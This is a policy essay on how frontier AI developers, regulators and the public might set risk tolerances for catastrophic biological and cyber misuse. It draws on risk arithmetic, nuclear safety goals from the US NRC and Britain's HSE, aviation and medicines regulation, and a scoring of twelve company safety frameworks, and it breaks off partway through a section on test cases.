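# Public consultation and regulator guidance in setting AI developers' risk tolerances for catastrophic harms

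## Risk tolerance and risk assessment

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity, that a decision-maker will accept. In artificial intelligence, the decision-makers are mostly frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a developer finishes a model, it has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections. Any release carries some chance that somebody will use the model to do enormous damage. Governments, outside experts and the public can influence that decision in several ways, which differ greatly in what they let an outsider change.

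Most of the discussion concerns two kinds of misuse. In biological misuse, a model helps someone obtain, grow and spread a dangerous pathogen when they could not otherwise do so. In cyber misuse, criminals or a state use a model to find software flaws, write code that exploits them, or carry out an entire intrusion. The key factor in both cases is uplift, the ability a model adds beyond what the person's other tools provide. A model that repeats a textbook gives very little uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

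Definitions of catastrophic harm vary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Companies tend to use looser terms, such as "severe".

Frontier developers publish their policies on these risks in documents called safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Most have done so with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, covers a model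 that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access and protecting the model's files from theft.

### How a risk assessment works

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the wider process of risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, following the international standards that other industries use. Planning includes setting the criteria for acceptable risk, before anyone estimates the risks. This order matters because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that has already seen an estimate has strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable.

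The arithmetic of an estimate is simple. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this once for a world without AI and once for a world with the model, then add up the differences across all the routes. "Expected" here means the average over a very long run of years, not a forecast for any one year.

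Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose a hypothetical attack has four stages, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance of completing all four is 0.16%. A model that raises the chance at one stage from 20% to 60% triples the total to 0.48%. But if another stage is physical, such as growing the agent, and has a 1% chance of success, then advice on the other stages cannot raise the total above 1%. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about biological attacks, where chatbots mostly help with information and the hardest stages often require materials and practical skill. They add that when an attacker can choose between several ways of acquiring or delivering an agent, treating that stage as if there were only one way understates the risk.

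People still have to supply the numbers, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work this takes. The researchers picked nine attack scenarios with four cybersecurity experts and estimated the baseline for each from threat intelligence and past cases. They then chose measurable signs of AI ability, such as test scores, and asked nine experts in a structured survey how much a given ability would raise each number in the scenario. Finally, they combined the answers into a total.

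Even careful estimates of this kind are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber estimate from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too limited for any numerical estimate.

### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. Experts believe that terrorists attempt a certain biological attack about once in ten years, that an attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that a success would kill 10,000 people. The yearly chance of a successful attack is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is 10 deaths a year. A developer has trained a model that, if released, would raise an attempt's chance of success to 1.5%. The yearly chance of a successful attack would then be 1.5 in 1,000, and the expected loss would be 15 deaths a year,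 5 more than without the model.

The developer's risk tolerance is an added yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for an attack of this size. The model adds an estimated 0.5 in 1,000, so the developer releases it. A public authority with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would keep the model off the market, because the added risk is five times that limit. The two accept the same estimate but reach opposite decisions because their tolerances differ.

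Their disagreement is about how much risk to accept, not about the facts of the attack, so more research would not settle it. Koessler and colleagues list what a person has to weigh when choosing a level: the harms against the benefits, how much the cost of reducing the risk should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. If the model would also speed up the search for new medicines, somebody has to decide how many expected deaths that is worth, which no test of the model measures.

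Estimating risk also involves value judgements, so the separation is less clean in practice than in logic. Someone has to choose which scenarios to count, over what period, and against what baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can matter more than any test result. Suppose that the invented developer releases five models, each adding 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of the attack. Compared with the previous model, every release is within the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. But after the fifth, the yearly chance has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 3.5 in 1,000, and the total added risk is two and a half times the tolerance.

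Relative figures can also mislead. The hypothetical model raises the chance of attack by 50%, but a 50% increase in the chance of a very rare event may add less risk than a 5% increase in the chance of a common one. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the increase stated in absolute terms.

### When the estimate is a range

Nobody could know that the added chance is exactly 0.5 in 1,000. Suppose the experts keep 0.5 as their best estimate but say the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 in 1,000, which is between 1 and 20 expected deaths a year. Both tolerances are then incomplete, because neither specifies which part of the range must stay under its limit.

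| Figure compared with the limit | Added yearly chance | Developer (limit 1 in 1,000) | Authority (limit 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.1 in 1,000 | Releases | Allows, exactly at its limit |
| Best estimate | 0.5 in 1,000 | Releases | Refuses |
| Midpoint of the range | 1.05 in 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Top of the range | 2 in 1,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

A developer that goes by the top of the range of risk estimates rejects the model, while an authority that goes by the bottom allows it, even though the authority's limit is ten times stricter. A usable tolerance therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number. Koessler and colleagues frame the choice as one between two errors, holding back a model that was safe enough and releasing one that was not. They think it prudent to leave a margin of safety, and a wider one where the harm is grave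 and irreversible. A softer rule might require the developer to run further tests before deciding whether to release a model that crosses the limit. This would at least make the party that wants the release do the work of narrowing the range.

An expected loss alone also doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from smaller, regular losses. The invented model has five expected deaths a year, but so does a product that kills five people every year. Some regulators accept fewer expected deaths when the deaths would come all at once. A tolerance can take that preference into account only if it gives likelihood and severity separately, rather than just their product.

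### From a tolerance to thresholds and safeguards

Test results don't directly show a developer whether it has met a risk tolerance such as 1 in 10,000, so it needs a way to get from the tolerance to things it can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of steps for doing this.

The developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event in words and quantify only its probability. Campos and colleagues then suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants a model to be very good at writing code might allocate more of the budget to cyber risk, which leaves less for other risks.

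The next stage is a risk model, which describes step by step how the harm would happen and gives each step a probability. It links test scores to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues give the example of asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Results on a test built from such tasks correspond to a specific change in risk, which is not true of most AI tests.

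The developer uses the risk model to derive pairs of thresholds, each consisting of a capability level and a safeguard level. If the AI model reaches the capability level, the safeguards must reach the paired level. Campos and colleagues call the two a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability level and the safeguard level determines the third. Their example, which they label fictional, is roughly that if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must protect the model's files to a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year.

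The developer then tests the model during training and after release, and checks that the safeguards work as well as the rule requires. If they fall short, the developer stops development until they improve.

In the invented case, the safeguards a model needs depend on the tolerance chosen. Under the authority's tolerance of 1 in 10,000, a model that adds a risk of 5 in 10,000 needs safeguards that remove four fifths of the added risk. The residual risk, the part left after safeguards, is then 1 in 10,000, exactly at the limit. Under the developer's tolerance, the same model needs no extra safeguards because its added risk is below the level that triggers them.

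Anterola and colleagues give a version with more realistic figures, though they stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They estimate the added cyber harm from open public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and how far access restrictions would have to reduce it. Keeping the harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and keeping it below $500 million would require cutting exposure to about 0.74%. The model and the criminals are the same in both results, and only the tolerance differs. I would not rely on either percentage, but halving the tolerance halves the permitted exposure regardless of the uncertain inputs.

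The sequence also lets a company replace a test without needing a new risk tolerance. For example, leading models now score about 93% on Cybench, so it can no longer be used to tell the strongest ones apart, and a company that had used it would need a new test.

### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues use the term risk threshold for a limit on estimated risk, or a stated tolerance. It specifies how much harm at what likelihood is too much, whereas a capability threshold specifies what a model has to be able to do before the developer acts. In the sequence above, the capability threshold is derived from the risk threshold, but the companies' frameworks usually set capability thresholds without risk thresholds.

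The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the case for capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It argues that developers can measure capabilities much more easily than risks, because there is little history to learn from and AI may fail in ways nobody has seen. It regards capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this argument. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and use risk thresholds to help set them, without basing them solely on unreliable risk estimates.

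However, a developer that sets a capability threshold but no explicit risk threshold still has a risk tolerance. It will release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model falls just short of the capability threshold, and with stronger safeguards if the model is above it. In both cases it accepts the risk that remains. That risk has some size even if nobody has estimated it, and moving the capability threshold changes the size. The developer therefore chooses a risk tolerance when it chooses a capability threshold, though nobody outside the company can tell from the threshold how much risk it accepts.

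Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, depends on whether a model gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is worded like a risk threshold but has no numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, examines a framework with this wording and gives it 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The review treats each capability threshold as an implicit tolerance and observes that the company will operate with a tolerance whether or not it states one. Campos and colleagues similarly say that developers across the industry define their tolerance through the safeguards they choose, in a form most third parties cannot make out.

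A company without a numerical risk tolerance may simply make a series of judgements, but each judgement still accepts some risk, and if the judgements are inconsistent, so is the unstated tolerance. That tolerance can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. If twice as many groups start attempting an attack, an unchanged capability threshold allows roughly twice the risk. Thresholds can also be stricter than a considered tolerance would require, because developers, as Koessler and colleagues note, have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and not how likely that is.

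### Five degrees of outside involvement

We can distinguish five degrees of involvement that an outside party, whether a regulator, a testing body or the public, might have in setting risk tolerances and assessing risk. The hypothetical case, with its single estimate of 0.5 in 1,000, shows what each would change.

1. Being told. The developer informs the authority of its test results or its plan to release. The authority now knows that the model adds 0.5 in 1,000, and the release goes ahead.
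2. Supplying or checking evidence. The authority runs its own tests, reviews the developer's estimate or contributes what it knows about attackers, on which governments often hold intelligence that companies lack. If its work raises the estimate to 1.2 in 1,000, the developer's own rule now forbids the release. The authority has changed the outcome without any say over the rule.
3. Commenting on thresholds. The developer asks where the limit should lie, and remains free to ignore the answer. The authority argues for 1 in 10,000. The developer may move or may stay at 1 in 1,000. Campos and colleagues recommend at least this much, in the form of public consultation and guidance from regulators where it is available.
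4. Having to agree. The developer needs the authority's permission, or the authority holds a veto. The model stays unreleased until the authority is satisfied. The authority need not publish its tolerance, which can then be just as hard to read as a company's.
5. Setting the level. The authority fixes 1 in 10,000 in advance, for every developer, and each developer works out how to meet it. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues would both like regulators to end up here.

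Being told about a decision does not by itself give an outsider any influence over it. Supplying evidence can affect the risk estimate. An outsider can address how much risk is acceptable only at the third degree of involvement, and can insist on an answer only at the fourth.

A higher degree does not necessarily include the lower ones. An authority could set the limit at 1 in 10,000 and leave every estimate to the developers, who would then have a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators who impose risk thresholds may have to produce their own risk estimates. Without such estimates, the hypothetical developer could revise its assumptions, report an added chance of 0.9 in 10,000, and release the same model under the stricter rule.

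## How nuclear power and other high-risk industries set acceptable risk

During the 1980s, nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain each set out in writing how much risk a power station may impose on the people around it. Both invited public comment on the text, and the records show which parts of these risk tolerances outside parties managed to change.

For three decades before that, American regulators had licensed reactors without a stated risk tolerance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to work out what this meant. (The EU's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues note, similarly requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems be "acceptable".) Hossein Nourbakhsh describes this period in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory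 Commission. Regulators judged each plant safe enough without quantifying the residual risk they were accepting. AI developers that set capability thresholds without a risk tolerance are in much the same position. Until the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975, the nuclear regulators also had no method for estimating the risk.

### The American safety goals

Shortly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the agency consider numerical safety goals. The presidential commission on the accident also urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for.

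The advisory committee sent the NRC a trial set of goals in October 1980. It considered choosing limits a mainly social and political task, and estimating risk a technical one. To set limits on cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once.

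Industry bodies made their own proposals, and in 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held two workshops where companies, public interest groups and academics debated the options. In February 1982 it published a draft policy for public comment. The draft set two qualitative goals and supported both with numerical limits. The first goal was that no individual should bear a significant additional risk from a nuclear plant. The second was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing means. The NRC revised the draft in March 1983 after comments from its advisory committee, the industry and the public. It then tested the revised policy for two years and issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

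| Element | 1982 draft | 1983 trial version | 1986 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths from reactor accidents | At most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Same | Same |
| Cancer deaths | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | Same | Same |
| Area for the cancer limit | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Large-scale melting of the reactor core | Under 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Same | Omitted |
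| Worth of avoiding one person-rem of radiation dose | $1,000, for improvements beyond the limits | $1,000, mainly for plants that miss a limit | Omitted |
| Large release of radioactive material | No figure | No figure | Under 1 in 1 million per reactor per year, proposed for further study |

The 0.1% is a share of risks that people already run, so it needs a baseline. Round numbers of about the right size for the United States show what it permits. Suppose that accidents of all kinds kill 5 in every 10,000 people each year, and that cancer kills 2 in every 1,000. The limits are then:

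prompt death: 5 in 10,000 × 0.1% = 5 in 10 million per year

cancer death: 2 in 1,000 × 0.1% = 2 in 1 million per year

Among 100,000 people living around a plant, cancer from other causes would kill about 200 a year. The plant could add an average of 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.

The industry proposed looser limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested limiting the individual risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, four times the total of the two limits above. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, forty times that total, arguing that people normally accept everyday risks of that size. The comparison is rough because the Forum's limit applied to the most exposed person and the NRC's to the average neighbour. Even so, people with largely the same technical knowledge proposed very different tolerances.

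The 0.1% figure stayed the same in all three versions. Nourbakhsh says that the NRC revised the draft in response to comments, but he doesn't trace any particular change to the public. One of the largest changes, reducing the distance used in the cancer limit from 50 miles to 10, came from a review by senior NRC staff, with the advisory committee's support.

Changing the radius from 50 miles to 10 affects how much risk the policy tolerates. The larger circle has 25 times the area of the smaller one. If people live evenly across the larger circle and all the added risk falls within the inner 10 miles, the average risk over 50 miles is a twenty-fifth of the average over 10. Under the earlier version, a plant could therefore impose up to 25 times as much cancer risk on its near neighbours as the later version allows and still meet the 0.1% limit. Real exposure would not stop abruptly at 10 miles,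 so the true factor would be smaller. Outsiders who comment only on the percentage can miss the choice of radius, which matters as much.

During the trial period, the NRC barred its staff from using the goals in licensing and parties from litigating them in its hearings. Staff compared a few past regulatory decisions with those the goals would have led to. They generally matched, though this depended on how staff applied the goals and handled uncertainty. The trial let the NRC see how a tolerance would work before any plant's licence depended on it.

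In its final statement, the NRC also chose to compare the mean of an uncertain risk estimate with the limit. The mean is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, so an unlikely but very bad possibility raises it. Using the mean therefore builds in some caution, but the NRC still wanted its staff to examine the range of values and the reasons for it.

Even in 1986 the goals did not bind plants directly. The Commission said the goals did not replace any existing regulation and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. Another NRC paper describes their influence as indirect, mainly through the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need new safety features. In terms of the five degrees of outside involvement, the Commission had set the level, but it used that level chiefly to judge its own rules, which operators had to obey.

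### Sizewell B and the British idea of tolerable risk

In Britain, the request for a stated risk tolerance came from a public inquiry into the Central Electricity Generating Board's plan to build a reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded in his 1986 report that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public, since "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

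The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It began as a discussion document, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1987), the official record of parliamentary debates. HSE published it in February 1988, and comments were due by 6 May (Hansard, 1988). The comments were in print by 9 January 1989 (Hansard, 1989). A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely and led HSE to set a stricter benchmark for new stations in the revised 1992 edition.

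Many experts had opposed this kind of openness. Some thought people could not understand risk figures, and others thought publishing them would only provoke objections. HSE held that experts alone should not judge whether a risk is tolerable, because other people have to bear it. It also observed that regulating a risk on society's behalf takes the decision away from the people exposed, and often moves the danger from one group to another. For example, a dam endangers the people who live below it, while people much further away share the benefits.

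HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. The distinction gives three zones. Above the upper boundary, a risk is intolerable in ordinary circumstances. Below the lower boundary, it is "broadly acceptable" and the regulator need not ask for improvements. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP.

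Koessler and colleagues report that, under 2020 guidance from Britain's present nuclear regulator, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For comparison, HSE puts the yearly risk of death at work at about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. It puts the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million, and the risk from lightning at about 1 in 10 million.

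HSE drew the levels largely from such comparisons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now licenses British reactors, also describes the method as comparison with risks that society bears in return for benefits. But HSE warned that not everyone sees equal numerical risks from different hazards as equivalent. People seem more willing to tolerate the risk of sudden death from electricity at home than an insidious danger such as poisoning, and radiation frightens many people partly because it can harm them without their noticing. Comparisons with mining or lightning can inform the choice of a limit, but someone still has to judge whether the risks are alike in the ways that matter.

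### As low as reasonably practicable

Under ALARP, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is more demanding than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a measure is not justified if its cost exceeds its benefit. The duty becomes stricter as the risk approaches the upper boundary.

A hypothetical plant could install a filter expected to prevent one death every 50 years. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £40,000 a year. If it costs £60,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, a plant whose risk is just below the intolerable level would probably have to install it anyway, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. A plant whose risk is near the broadly acceptable level might not have to.

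The American trial policy of 1983, by contrast, called for no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives. A British operator whose risk is below the upper boundary still has to consider what else it can reasonably do to reduce it. It also has to satisfy the inspectors, who can withhold consent for a particular operation, order changes and keep a reactor shut after maintenance. HSE said that cost does not excuse a breach of the most serious requirements, even if compliance would put the employer out of business.

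The public could comment on the general level of risk, and HSE consulted representatives of the people at risk when it wrote detailed standards. The commission that oversaw HSE had a chairman and nine members, who represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. Inspectors made the decisions about individual reactors, and by law the commission could not instruct HSE in a particular licensing case.

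### Aviation and medicines

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It finds that in all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that their products meet it. Every company of the same type in a country follows the same rules, and outside inspectors keep checking that they comply. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on developers to govern themselves.

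The comparison is a useful guide to who does what, but some of its details are imprecise. For example, it describes the American figure of 1 in 10,000 for reactor core damage as a requirement on operators, although the NRC left that figure out of its 1986 goals.

Aviation has the most famous numerical target. Under American guidance quoted by Koessler and colleagues, failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a hypothetical fleet flying 50 million hours a year, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur on average once every 20 years. The target is set for technical failures rather than deaths, so a manufacturer can test and analyse its systems without predicting how many passengers will be aboard. It does not cover every cause of a crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration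 also has detailed rules for design, maintenance and operation.

Medicines regulators mostly weigh each drug's benefits against its risks. In the United States, as Behrens and Özcan describe, a manufacturer runs laboratory studies and clinical trials to show that a drug's benefits to patients outweigh its side effects. The regulator can therefore tolerate a severe side effect in a drug for a deadly disease that it would not tolerate in a headache remedy. Denmark's regulator expresses the judgement as a ratio of benefit to risk and keeps monitoring patients after the drug goes on sale, so the assessment can change.

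A patient who takes a medicine usually gets the benefit as well as the risk, and can often refuse it, but a person who dies in an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the model. Case-by-case approval could still suit AI, because models differ and their benefits matter, but the regulator would have to weigh benefits to some people against deaths among others.

### What transfers to AI

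The easiest part to transfer to AI is the division of labour, in which an authority chooses and publishes a tolerance and each developer must prove that its model meets it. The NRC's trial method would also work, since a regulator could apply a proposed tolerance to past model releases and see which ones it would have stopped, without binding anyone. ALARP would add a duty to keep reducing risk below the fixed limit. Even a developer whose model was within its tolerance, like the invented one in the previous section, would have to adopt a safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

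#### Failure data

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators can collect failure rates for parts such as valves and pumps, and combine them to estimate the risk of the whole system failing. AI developers have little comparable data on catastrophic misuse. But nuclear regulators also had very little experience of severe accidents when they wrote their goals, and the NRC acknowledged large gaps in its knowledge of how a melting core behaves. The advisory committee thought numerical goals would still give engineers a yardstick for their judgement. Scarce data is therefore a weaker objection to stating a tolerance than to using it as a strict test for each release.

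In 1987 the committee responded by ranking the goals in levels, with broad health goals at the top and more measurable plant targets below them, much as a developer might derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance. The targets were not quite consistent. The committee wanted a large release of radioactive material to happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its lower-level targets were a core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and a less than one-in-ten chance that a melt would lead to a large release. A plant that just met both lower targets would have a large release about once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the higher goal allowed. The committee called the one-in-ten figure a minimum. Still, an AI model could similarly pass its capability tests while exceeding the risk tolerance behind them, unless someone checks that the thresholds are strict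 enough to meet that tolerance.

#### A defined plant or product

A reactor stays on one site near a known population, whereas an AI model can run in many places at once, and its risk depends on the tools people connect to it and the safeguards around each copy. A regulator setting a risk limit for AI would first have to specify whether the limit covers a single model, a product built on it, all of a developer's models and products, or the whole industry.

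The exposed population is also much larger for AI. If a reactor has 10,000 neighbours and each faces an added risk of accidental death of 5 in 10 million a year, the limit calculated above, one death is expected every 200 years. In a country of 300 million people, the same individual limit would allow 150 expected deaths a year. The invented AI model would meet that limit, because it added 5 expected deaths a year, one-thirtieth of the number allowed.

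A limit on individual risk is therefore not enough for a technology that can endanger everyone at once. HSE discussed a broader measure that would multiply deaths, economic losses and social disruption by their probabilities and add up the results. It admitted that such different harms would be hard to price. American safety goals counted only deaths, whereas the legal definitions of AI catastrophe also include a billion dollars in damage.

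#### Deliberate misuse by third parties

The NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low but set no numerical target for them. Biological and cyber misuse of AI are risks of the same kind.

Engineers often protect a plant with back-up safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But an attacker can look for one method that defeats both, then reuse it. HSE described a milder form of this problem in software, where designers working separately sometimes make similar mistakes, so their systems fail together. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rate of its model's refusals by that of its monitoring can therefore greatly underestimate the remaining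 risk.

#### Harm outside the licensing country

Nuclear accidents can cross borders, but countries still largely set their own risk tolerances. Many International Atomic Energy Agency standards are not legally binding. Behrens and Özcan report that France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Aviation is closer to a common system because aircraft have to land in other countries, and 193 states belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization.

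An AI model that one country approves can help an attacker anywhere. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should help to judge it, but many of the people at risk from a model will live outside the country that approves it. The American and British procedures for reactors offer little guidance on this problem, because they dealt with domestic plants and focused on people living nearby.

#### The speed of change

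The NRC began its safety goal project in the autumn of 1980 and finished the policy nearly six years later. Britain took about as long to go from Layfield's report to the revised tolerability document. Reactors run for decades, so regulators could still apply the results after such a delay, but AI developers replace their leading models many times in that period.

HSE kept its overall tolerance separate from the detailed principles that inspectors used to assess designs, so inspectors could adapt those principles to a new type of reactor without reconsidering how much risk to tolerate. An AI regulator could likewise keep one tolerance while changing its tests and required safeguards. It would also need to reassess models after release, as medicines regulators do with drugs. Reassessment works for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can still restrict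 or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model's files, neither the developer nor the regulator can take them back.

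## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about outside input on risk tolerance

American and British nuclear regulators published their draft risk tolerances for comment before settling them. AI developers made a looser promise in May 2024, when sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit. In the second paragraph of AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they should define with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate".

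A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Because the commitments include the words "as appropriate", each company can decide whether to ask its government for input. The UK government described the promise more firmly in its press release, where it wrote that companies "will take input" on their thresholds, while the commitments use "should".

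Other paragraphs give governments smaller roles. Companies are to share unpublished details with their home governments, again as appropriate, which is the first of the five degrees of involvement (being told). They are also to consider the results of tests by governments and other outside evaluators, which is the second degree. Only the paragraph on thresholds addresses the risk tolerance, and it goes no further than the third degree (commenting). The text does not give governments a veto or let them set the tolerance.

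The Frontier AI Safety Commitments mention the public only once, in the last paragraph. There, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks, judging whether the safety framework is adequate and checking that the company follows it. The words "if at all" mean that a company can keep this promise by stating that it involves none of these groups.

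Governments also made a commitment in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. Such thresholds could have given each company something specific to adopt or dispute. The companies, meanwhile, had to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

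### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, found twelve published frameworks. They name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework but not produced one. Some of the twelve come from developers, such as NVIDIA, that the UK government added to the original sixteen signatories by February 2025.

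The researchers scored each company's framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% that it only acknowledges it, and 25% that it partly addresses it. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

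Overall scores are low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 51%.

One criterion is whether a company consults the public, or seeks regulators' guidance where it is available, when it sets its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scores 10% and the other eleven companies score 0%. Another criterion is whether a company justifies departing from the norms of other industries. For example, a developer that accepted a higher chance of mass death than a nuclear regulator would allow would need to explain why. All twelve companies score 0% on this criterion.

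People consulted would in any case have had little to comment on, because no company states its risk tolerance as both a likelihood and a severity. A few state only the severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. Meta describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and has the highest score for a tolerance stated in words, 75%.

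The harm described in OpenAI's definition is at least ten times as large as in xAI's when measured in deaths, and more than a hundred times as large when measured in money. These differences do not show which company is more cautious, because outsiders do not know what likelihood of harm each company tolerates. A company that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of a large disaster may be stricter than one that tolerates a 10% chance of a smaller one.

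### How little consultation counts in the total

The overall scores reveal almost nothing about outside input. The study has four equally weighted dimensions, so risk analysis and evaluation makes up 25% of the total. Setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of that dimension, the process for setting it 20% of that part, and outside guidance half of the process. The criterion's share of the total is therefore:

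0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00875, or 0.875%

A company that went from ignoring outsiders to consulting them perfectly would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point. Google DeepMind's 10% for consultation adds about 0.09 of a percentage point to its overall score of 20%. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from its governance and safeguards, and it would stay ahead of Google DeepMind even if Google DeepMind scored 100% for consultation.

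### Three cases that test the scoring

In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic thanks outside groups for their input and commits to seeking outside input when it assesses capabilities and safeguards. The researchers give it 10% for that commitment under a separate criterion, on checks of its safeguards against misuse, and 0% for consultation about its risk tolerance. The 0% seems right, because an expert who advises on whether a safeguard works is helping to estimate the residual risk and may never be asked how much of it is acceptable.

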